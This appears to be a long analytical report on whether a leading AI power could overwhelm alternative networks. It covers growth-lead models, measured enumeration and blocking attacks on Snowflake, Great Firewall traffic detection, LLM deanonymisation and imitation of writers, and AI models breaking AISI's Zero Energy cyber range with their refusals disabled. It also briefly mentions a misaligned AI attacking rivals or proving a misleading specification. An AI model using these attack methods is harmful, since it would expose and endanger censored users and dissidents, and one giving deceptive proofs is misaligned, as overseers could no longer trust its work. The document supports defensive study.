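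The follower has better prospects in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the United States and China. The United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI mainly assists people. Once AI works independently, output depends more on the number and capability of the AI agents a country runs, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States. But most people who might want to avoid depending on a dominant AI cannot build on China's scale.

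### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested two packages of measures that the follower adopts once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains to slow its research and hardware construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses certification rules, procurement bans and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, so that the leader earns and learns less. The table shows how often each package prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

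| Measure | Strength | Prevented, accumulation only | Prevented, intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30% | 3% |
| | Medium | 68% | 6% |
| | Strong | 93% | 12% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 10% | 0.3% |
| | Medium | 15% | 0.6% |
| | Strong | 19% | 0.8% |

The most encouraging result is that the follower can prevent over 90 percent of accumulation-driven cases, but this holds only for the strongest version of denial and is based on about 80 runs. Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years in the accumulation cases and 1.3 years in the explosion cases.

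Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma modelled it. The strong version lowers *a* by 0.06, so *a* becomes negative only if it started below 0.06. A follower that could interfere more with the leader's research would presumably do better. Acting earlier also helps. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the explosion cases when the follower started at a much smaller gap.

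These options are open to a government that can restrict something the leader needs, such as chip exports, but not to a volunteer network or a small company. Sytsma did not test ways for a follower to make itself harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes closer to addressing this. Drawing on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry, the RAND paper proposes to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

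### Income is not the same as control

A hundredfold income gap would not by itself shut down anyone's network. The follower might still be getting richer, but much more slowly than the leader, and Sytsma explicitly does not claim that the leader could coerce it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, made a similar point about economic dominance to Tom Davidson. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. Operators of parallel infrastructure would not usually have a nuclear deterrent, so they can take less reassurance from the comparison than states can.

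The leader could also deprive an alternative of chips without attacking it, by outbidding the follower for the limited supply. At the top of Sytsma's range, a bloc spends a tenth of its output on AI hardware. If the two blocs had equal populations and a hundredfold income gap, the leader's annual hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire output.

The model leaves out third countries and alliances, which might help a follower. It also treats AI as a perfect replacement for human labour and keeps the strength of every feedback constant. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would settle at some large size instead of widening for ever. Most importantly for this subject, Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want. The results therefore apply more readily to a captured system than to a misaligned one, which might attack its rivals long before it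 was 100 times richer.

### Could one country or company outgrow everyone else?

Sytsma builds partly on work by Davidson, who argued in 2025 that a country might come to dominate the world through economic growth alone. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, with the leader currently 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, the follower is about 14 years behind. If AI then speeds up growth until economies double every two years, a 14-year lag equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy becomes 128 times as large as the follower's.

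Trade makes this harder, because a country with a quarter of world output, such as the United States, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves. Davidson therefore thinks it would first need to reach more than half. He considers this possible, since Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. He sees copying as the bigger obstacle. American AI companies, for example, would want to sell their services to German manufacturers, who would then produce the robots that the AI designed. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

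Kokotajlo thought copying would be too slow to matter. If the leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, German engineers would still need months or years to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, when an imitator has the finished product to study.

Davidson assumed the Germans would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo assumed they would have much worse AI or none. Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead in a scenario like *AI 2027* might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He conceded that a follower with the weaker AI might well be unable to copy quickly enough. But he expected improvements in software alone to run out eventually, after which others would get equally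 good AI and might have years to catch up in manufacturing.

Both expected spying to become less effective once AIs had replaced the human staff who could leak secrets. Davidson thought this would make little difference, because companies learn more from rivals' products and announcements. He thought OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to imitate just by publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computing time per answer. Keeping up this way depends on the leader continuing to sell and publish, so rivals would have much less to copy if the leader kept its best models for internal use.

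Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson argued that ASML could demand a large share of a leading AI company's profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since such firms keep important data offline and in people's heads, and he thought replacing ASML's machines would take many months even with its suppliers' help.

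He was more persuaded by Kokotajlo's argument that if the leader could sabotage every other advanced AI project for years, ASML would have no runner-up to wait for. A chokepoint company's bargaining power therefore depends on the survival of a strong competitor to the leader, which the company cannot guarantee by itself.

Davidson considered whether a single company could also outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the company owns $1 trillion of factories and machines, everyone else owns about $400 trillion, and a rival will catch up in AI in nine months. To overtake everyone else by then, the company would have to double its holdings every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson originally bet against this because he expected the first highly automated factories to take about a year to double. After the discussion, he concluded that the company would have smarter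 AI and more time than he had allowed for. He then considered its success more plausible but still bet against it.

Kokotajlo was less sure that factories would be the limit. He thought there was a 5 to 50 percent chance that superintelligent AIs could go from a data centre to building something like nanobots in under three months, and Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent.

### The mistake in Kokotajlo's earlier argument

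Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even fairly gradual AI progress could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he claimed, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered the world, as the Germany of 1939 might have done if it had appeared in 1910. At that faster pace, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and he thought an AI project could keep one.

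One commenter doubted the German example, arguing that the tanks of 1939 would have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not have supplied an army like that.

Kokotajlo himself later found a more serious problem. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose every company discovers 100 ideas a year, and the leader is three years ahead because it has 300 ideas that nobody else knows. If everyone speeds up tenfold, its rivals will find 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas will keep it ahead for less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

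He compared the companies to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If all companies keep their discoveries to themselves, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still believed that a short lead would be decisive for anyone who could keep it, and that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably keep one. Followers benefit from others' progress while most AI research is public, but they would benefit much less if the leading laboratories stopped publishing and relied on their own AIs for most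 discoveries.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead in months can be converted into years of ordinary progress by multiplying it by the leader's speed. For a six-month lead, the results are:

| Speed of progress | Ordinary progress in six months |
|---|---|
| 3 times normal | 1.5 years |
| 10 times normal | 5 years |
| 100 times normal | 50 years |

A gap of some months, like the one between open-weight and closed models, could therefore be a nuisance or a catastrophe for defenders, depending on the speed of research. At 3 times normal speed, they would face technology from the near future, while at 100 times they would be like an army from 1976 fighting one from 2026, if military technology kept pace with research. Kokotajlo used this last conversion in his exchange with Davidson, and suggested that over the past century a military lead of 20 to 40 years has been enough for a small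 nation to beat a large one.

The calculation assumes the leader moves at full speed for all six months. If its pace instead rose exponentially from normal to 100 times normal over that period, it would have made only about 11 years of ordinary progress.

The size of a lead also depends on how it is measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in a race to build advanced AI, distinguishes calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If the leader has been moving 10 times as fast as the follower, the follower would need five years at its own pace to make up a six-month calendar lag, unless it could copy some of the leader's ideas.

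The weakest part of the conversion is the step from research to physical power. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Suppose a new weapon normally takes four years to design and four years to get into production, and AI speeds up only the design work, making it 100 times faster. The whole process then takes just over four years instead of eight, so a six-month lead is worth about one year of ordinary progress instead of 50. AI could presumably shorten construction too, by converting existing factories or directing workers better, but it would have to speed up every slow step to get close to the figure in the table.

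Slow construction also holds back the people building an alternative. If they start only after the leader has become hostile, they will probably have to rely on the chips and power stations they already have. Slow construction also does not delay an attack on their software.

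## Attack experiments on censorship-resistant networks

The economic models leave out direct attacks on other people's networks. Researchers have measured several such attacks on Snowflake, an add-on that helps people in censored countries reach Tor. Snowflake relies on two of the conditions described earlier: a refuge outside the censor's reach and high collateral damage from blocking.

### How Snowflake hides its users

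Snowflake is designed to stay ahead of censors' blocklists by using many proxies and constantly replacing them. Volunteers abroad run most of these proxies through a browser extension that forwards a stranger's traffic while the browser is open. A user's software sends a short message to a central server, the broker, which finds a free volunteer. The user's computer then connects to the volunteer's, which forwards the encrypted traffic to another server and on into Tor. If the volunteer closes the browser, the user's software requests another volunteer and continues where it stopped.

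The message to the broker travels through a large company's web service, so a censor would have to block that service to stop it. The connection to the volunteer uses WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in web browsers, and is meant to look like a call.

Bocovich, Breault and colleagues (2024) report in *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* that about 35,000 people were using the system at any one time in March 2024, through some 140,000 proxy addresses a day. About half of the addresses changed within 20 hours.

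Snowflake's design assumes that a censor cannot list most of the proxies before they change, and that blocking them all at once would do the censor too much harm. Bocovich and colleagues concede that any censor willing to block WebRTC can block their system. Turkmenistan's government already blocks large parts of the internet, so another indiscriminate block does little extra harm there. Snowflake never had more than a few tens of users in the country, and their number has dropped to zero at least twice.

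### Listing the proxies

Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*. For 48 days in May and June 2025, they ran two programs that posed as users and repeatedly requested proxies from the live broker. One drew on a pool of about 159,700 proxies, mostly browsers and phones, and the other on a pool of about 2,400 that can serve almost any user and often run on rented servers. Together the programs found 21,443 addresses in almost 1,000 networks, each a set of addresses run by one organisation, such as an internet provider.

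The programs found 67 new addresses per thousand answers in the first week and 18 in the last. The broker favours proxies with spare capacity, so it kept returning the same large, stable ones. The 1 percent of proxies returned most often made up 36 percent of the answers from the larger pool and 28 percent from the smaller one.

Chen and colleagues estimated, without blocking anyone, what would happen if a censor blocked every address it had seen on earlier days. By the end of the 48 days, a user would have failed about 25 times before finding a working proxy. At three seconds per attempt, this takes a little over a minute, which is annoying but bearable.

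### The arithmetic of turnover

The number of working addresses an attacker knows is roughly the number it discovers per hour multiplied by the hours an address lasts. Chen and colleagues assume in their simulations that 2.7 percent of proxies disappear every hour, which gives an average lifetime of 1/0.027, or 37 hours.

In the larger pool, the attacker found 13,152 addresses in 48 days, or 11.4 per hour. Multiplying that hourly rate by 37 gives about 420 working addresses, or 0.3 percent of the pool. Even if every address it found had still worked, it would have known only 8 percent of the pool.

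The smaller pool is more exposed. The attacker found 7.2 of its addresses per hour, so it would know about 270 working ones, or 11 percent of the pool. But rented servers tend to keep their addresses for longer. If the addresses lasted ten times as long, a case that Chen and colleagues also simulated, the same rate of discovery would reveal practically the whole pool.

These percentages make the attacker look weaker than it was. If a user of the larger pool needs about 26 failed attempts for each success, about 96 percent of the broker's answers must name an address the attacker already has. The attacker had found only a small part of the pool, but it was the part the broker was handing out. Even without further updates, its list would still have covered about 80 percent of the proxies seen the next day and about 65 percent within two weeks. The size of a volunteer network is therefore a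 poor guide to how hard it is to block.

Chen and colleagues simulated the full network for 30 days, using the real broker software with about 125,000 imitation proxies and 61,600 imitation users. Their standard attacker ran 32 fake users, each asking for a proxy every second. Together, the fake users made about 115,000 requests an hour, while only about 3,400 new proxies appeared each hour. The attacker found 95 percent of all the proxies that appeared during the 30 days. With two fake users it found 71 percent, and with about six it found 94 percent, so an attacker needs very little money to get most of the benefit.

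By the same arithmetic, an attacker that discovers 95 percent of 3,400 new proxies an hour knows close to 120,000 working ones. Users then depend on proxies too new for the attacker to have found. If the attacker takes an hour on average to find and block a new proxy, about 3,300 of the 125,000 are usable at any time. If it takes a minute, about 56 are usable, far too few for tens of thousands of people.

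Faster turnover did not stop the 32 fake users from listing the proxies, but it made their list go out of date sooner:

| Proxies replaced per hour | Requests that failed at first | Median retries when a request failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.675% | 99.8% | 14 |
| 2.7% (standard) | 86% | 3 |
| 5.4% | 57% | 2 |
| 10.8% | 31% | 1 |

In the standard case, most people still got through quickly, although the unluckiest 1 percent of failed requests needed more than 100 retries. This result depends heavily on the assumption that users stay connected to one proxy for about three hours. Snowflake does not publish the real figure. When Chen and colleagues assumed 30 minutes, nearly every request failed at first and the median rose to 200 retries, because users had to come back for new proxies more often. They regard the simulations as better evidence of which factors matter than of how long users would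 wait.

### Blocking whole networks

A censor can also block every address belonging to an internet provider, including those of proxies it has never seen. In the live data, blocking the 1 percent of networks where proxies appeared most often would have cut off just over 30 percent of the observed proxies. It would have blocked none of the 100 most popular websites and about 2.5 percent of the top million. Blocking 5 percent of the networks would have cut off more than half of the proxies and about 3.5 percent of the top million sites. These blocks would affect few websites because most volunteers run proxies at home, and home internet providers host few sites.

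The effect on users is smaller than these losses suggest. If the broker hands out the remaining proxies as often as before, users would average fewer than one failed attempt per successful connection after 30 percent of all proxies were blocked, and one after half were. Home and mobile internet providers together held over 80 percent of the proxies, so blocking all those providers would raise the average to at least four. The estimate rose into the thousands only when the censor blocked every network in which it had ever seen a proxy. Those networks included Amazon's, and adding Amazon to the blocklist raised the share of top-100 websites blocked from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. Adding Cloudflare, which delivers many companies' web pages, raised it from 8 to 18 percent.

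The threat of collateral damage therefore still gives some protection against a censor who needs the web, though less than Snowflake's designers had hoped. Counting only blocked websites also understates the damage, because blocking a home provider interrupts games, file sharing and calls with its customers. Chen and colleagues left those losses for later work. An opponent that could do without Amazon and Cloudflare would have no reason to limit itself to the less damaging version of the attack.

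### What the designers changed

Chen and colleagues also simulated two dishonest proxies that misreported how busy they were. The broker sent them almost 20 percent of all users, and they could have recorded those users' addresses or dropped their traffic. Snowflake's developers fixed this flaw in April 2026. In March they had begun having the broker tell each proxy when it may next ask for a user, and in August they added code that turns away proxies that ask too early. These limits should stop large or aggressive proxies from crowding out the rest, but the developers are still working out the best intervals.

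The designers decided against limiting how often users can ask for a proxy, since honest users often need several attempts and may share an address with many others. An attacker can therefore still list proxies by posing as many users.

These experiments tested only limited attacks. To protect real users, the live programs sent a request only about once every ten seconds, and the largest simulated attack used about 300 fake users. Nobody tried to break into the broker or the volunteers' computers, or to persuade volunteers to quit. A capable AI might be able to do all of these. The researchers also helped the designers by reporting weaknesses and giving them time to make repairs, which a hostile AI would not do, and Bocovich worked on both sides.

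In Snowflake's threat model, the censor controls only the user's network and cannot reach the volunteers. The experiments do not test an opponent that can act against volunteers in every country.

### Recognising disguised traffic

A censor that cannot find the proxies may still recognise the traffic. Many circumvention tools encrypt every byte, so their data looks random and has no fixed pattern for a filter to match. In November 2021, China's national filter, the Great Firewall, began blocking such traffic in real time. Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out how it did this by sending test data between computers in China and the United States and recording which connections failed (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023).

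The tools' disguise made them detectable, because the filter let through anything that resembled ordinary traffic, such as readable text or a normal web connection, and blocked the rest. When Wu and colleagues applied the rules they had inferred to traffic at an American university, they found that the rules would have blocked about 0.6 percent of all connections. The firewall's operators seem to have considered even this too many, since the firewall inspected only connections to certain data centres and blocked only about a quarter of those that matched.

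Even a small error rate blocks many innocent connections, because most traffic is innocent. Suppose one connection in 10,000 belongs to a circumvention tool. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.6 percent of the others cuts off about 60 innocent connections for each one it is meant to block. With an error rate of one in a million, it would cut off about one innocent connection for every 100 correct blocks. A much better detector would avoid most of the collateral damage that deters censors from blocking these tools, so even a censor who cares about that damage would have much less reason to hold back.

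Wu and colleagues passed their findings to the tools' developers, who began releasing changes in January 2022. These changes reportedly still worked in February 2023. According to a timeline in GFW Report's talk on the same research, *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, this kind of blocking ended on 15 March 2023. In October 2022, China had already started another kind, aimed at tools that imitate ordinary encrypted web connections.

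Snowflake has been through similar rounds of blocking and repair in Russia. In December 2021, some Russian providers began blocking it by detecting a quirk in how it opened connections, and a corrected version took a few weeks to reach users. Reports of filtering based on another quirk arrived in July 2022, and the fix came only in February 2023. Outside researchers had described both weaknesses in 2020, but the developers had not had time to fix them. Lantern's *WebRTC-based pluggable transport*, a reading list from the makers of another circumvention tool, records new Russian filtering of Snowflake starting on 30 March 2026.

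AI could help defenders by repairing known weaknesses that a small team has put off. But users still have to receive and install each new version, possibly over the connection that the censor has just blocked. Defenders have kept up with opponents who change their methods every few months. An AI that found a new way to distinguish the network's traffic from other traffic every day would give them much less time to respond.

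### Recognising the writer

Snowflake and Tor hide where a message comes from, but they do not change how it is written. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify who wrote a single text without web access, a list of candidates or other samples of the author's writing.

The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and ran this test alone to protect the reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 percent of the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49 percent. When the researchers gave Fable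 a public list of 3,672 reviewers to choose from, its accuracy on a sample rose to 76 percent.

The same model found the username behind 31 percent of recent comments on Reddit. The figure was 69 percent for people who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year and 2 percent for people with no earlier posts there. On the recent public texts, the model was right 87 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 25 percent. An attacker could therefore ignore the low-confidence guesses and act on the rest.

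AI models can often link a username to a legal name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a web-searching AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agent correctly identified 67 percent and wrongly identified 7 percent, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. The result probably overstates the danger to careful people, because all 338 had originally linked their accounts publicly to their professional profiles.

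Desai and colleagues' method also depends on how much of a person's writing a model has seen. Fable named 76 percent of the conference reviewers it rated as very familiar and none of those it rated as completely unfamiliar. People who have published little are still fairly safe. But the organisers of an alternative network have probably written a lot in public, and deleting that writing now would not remove it from existing models.

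Rewriting a text with AI only partly hides who wrote it. After another model disguised the style, Opus's accuracy at identifying the writer fell from 17 to 10 percent on Reddit comments and from about 41 to 15 percent on a smaller set of private reviews. The subject matter and the writer's opinions still give clues, and removing them would also remove much of what the person wanted to say.

AI models also differ in this ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested on this task, identified just 5 percent of the conference reviewers. This is only one small model, but the gap suggests that the actor with the best AI could identify far more of its opponents than those opponents could identify of its supporters.

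Models can also imitate the people they recognise. Opus wrote comments in the style of 166 Reddit users who were very familiar to it and whom it had identified from their real comments. When the researchers showed it the imitations, it attributed at least one to the intended person for 45 percent of the users. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool people. If the imitations did fool people, an attacker could join a dissident network under a trusted member's name without blocking anything.

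## Tests of AI attackers against defended systems and encryption

Every alternative network runs on computers, and an opponent who can break into those computers doesn't need to block the network. Nobody tried to break in during the Snowflake experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tried it on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Its results are some of the best evidence on whether defenders with weaker AI could keep their machines secure.

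### What one model generation changed

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges, a small and weakly defended network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyberattacks, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds the numbers of runs, times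 and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 77 percent, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

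The rate of successful break-ins therefore rose from zero to 100 percent in one generation of models. The gap between the same two generations was much smaller in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation that included many shorter tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent on network attack exercises, against 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

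A modest improvement on short tasks can become a huge one on a long attack, possibly because the risk of failure compounds with each step. Suppose an attack has 30 steps that must all succeed, and the attacker gets one try at each. An attacker with an 85 percent success rate per step completes the whole attack less than 1 percent of the time. At 94 percent per step, it completes the attack 16 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 74 percent. Real models can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a rival that seems slightly behind on most tests could still fail at nearly all long attacks.

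The low cost also weakens the argument that a leader could not afford to attack every alternative. If 10,000 separately run networks were each as hard to break into as Zero Energy, attacking all of them once would cost about $1.7 million in model usage.

### How realistic the test was

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. This hardly matters here, because the owner of a captured system could do the same, though it matters a great deal for predicting what customers can do with the models.

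*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that made the attack easier than it might be in reality. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI that could respond to an intrusion. AISI had disabled one group of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. If the router was misconfigured for all three models, this cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed and the other two succeeded.

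The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limitation. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, scoring 52 percent against 51. An alert team might have noticed the intruder during a 15-hour attack and cut it off. Volunteers who run a network in their spare time would struggle to keep watch like this, and would probably need an AI to do it.

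Zero Energy was also small and ran entirely on its own machines. AISI considers this unusual, since most modern companies rely on cloud services. But a network built to avoid the dominant providers would probably look more like Zero Energy than an ordinary company.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", so strong defences may still hold against some of these models. AISI nonetheless considers its results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

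### What has happened to real networks

Reports from real networks were at first more reassuring. Martin (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, though the NCSC's head expected one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

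On 24 November, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the attackers had combined automated tools meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission.

Even so, the NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness. Their tools were fast, persistent and cheap, but noisy and so easy to detect. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

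This is good evidence that careful defenders can withstand attackers whose AI is no better than their own. It is weaker evidence about an attacker with a capability lead, because people who use cheap open models are not at the frontier. A week later, after AISI published its test, NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Reducing exposure is difficult for a public network like Snowflake, which has to answer requests from strangers.

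Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports, using figures from the security company VulnCheck, that more than 100,000 flaws were on record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent, which is encouraging, but it implies that the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The count also includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and a capable leader would try to hide its attacks.

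### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI also helps defenders find flaws, but software maintainers still have to fix them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given Mythos Preview to selected organisations to help them secure their software, and it keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI finds. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 percent of the total had a confirmed fix.

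Some of the reports may have been recent or minor, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Large organisations can also fix flaws much faster. The NCSC's head said that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in the kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Alternative networks depend on many small volunteer projects, which rarely have that many developers.

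A fix protects users only once they install it. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems, The Record reported. Some devices won't get the updates because their makers no longer support them. The NCSC advises organisations to replace these devices or bring them back into support, as quoted in Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. This could be expensive for a network built from old phones and routers, and impossible if the leader controls the supply of new ones.

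In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems were not yet reliable. An attacker can retry after a failure, but a defender who lets an unreliable AI change a working system may break it.

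### The exposure window

The defenders' disadvantage can be expressed in months. Suppose the leader's AI finds a flaw as soon as it is able to, and the leader tells nobody. The defenders find the same flaw when their own AI reaches that level, and then have to fix it and install the fix. The leader can use the flaw for this long:

exposure window = defenders' lag in AI + time to patch

The patching times in the table are assumptions, chosen to cover a very fast organisation and two slower ones.

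| Defenders' lag | Patched within a day | Patched in 1 month | Patched in 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 13 months | 15 months |

Fast patching cannot make up for a long lag. Defenders who are 12 months behind and patch within a day are exposed for twice as long as those who are three months behind and take three months to patch. Even the shortest exposure window in the table is about 140 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy.

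The window also determines how many usable flaws the leader has at any time. If it finds 10 a month in the software a network relies on, and each stays open for seven months, it has about 70 to choose from. Cutting the window to one month would leave 10, which is still more than an attacker needs.

During the lag, only the leader knows about the flaw. Once a fix is public, everyone else can study it and attack people who have not installed it. The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. A parallel network would have to deal with ordinary criminals as well as the leader.

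The calculation is pessimistic in some ways, because human researchers may find a flaw before the defenders' AI does, insiders at a captured company may leak it, and the leader may report flaws voluntarily, as Anthropic does now. But it optimistically assumes that defenders search everything as soon as they can, although they may have far fewer computers. The lag may also be longer than it looks, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Buterin's view that security will eventually favour defence depends on keeping this lag close to zero.

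### Software with proofs

A defence that does not depend on finding flaws before the leader does would be much more useful. Formal verification comes closest. Developers write a precise description of what a program must do, prove mathematically that the code always does it, and have a computer check every step of the proof. If the proof is valid and the description is right, the code contains no violation of that description for even a cleverer attacker to find.

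The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core's 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years, which helps explain why most software has no such proof. AI could greatly reduce that effort. The cryptographer Matthew Green observed on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that many recent advances in AI mathematics came with proofs that a computer can check.

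This could even let defenders use a stronger AI that they do not trust. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so they could ask the AI for a program and its proof, then check the proof on their own machines. However, Green warns that such proofs are very sensitive to how people phrase the statement to be proved, and that experts often have to examine that statement. A misaligned AI could supply a valid proof of a statement that leaves out something important.

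A proof about software also doesn't rule out a faulty chip or a bribed administrator. Encryption programs depend on nobody being able to solve certain mathematical problems quickly, which no proof about their code can establish.

### What AI has found in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method intended to withstand quantum computers. The second is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to assess its safety margin. Neither attack affected systems in use.

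A more serious announcement came in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and are as old as the methods, so even perfectly written software would be vulnerable. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from the American standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics.

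Two US government notices from 2 December appear to conflict on how serious the encryption flaws are. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in one notice, while the National Security Agency (NSA) alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in the other. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The notices could both be accurate if the flaws are useful mainly to a rich attacker who wants particular secrets, but nobody has confirmed this.

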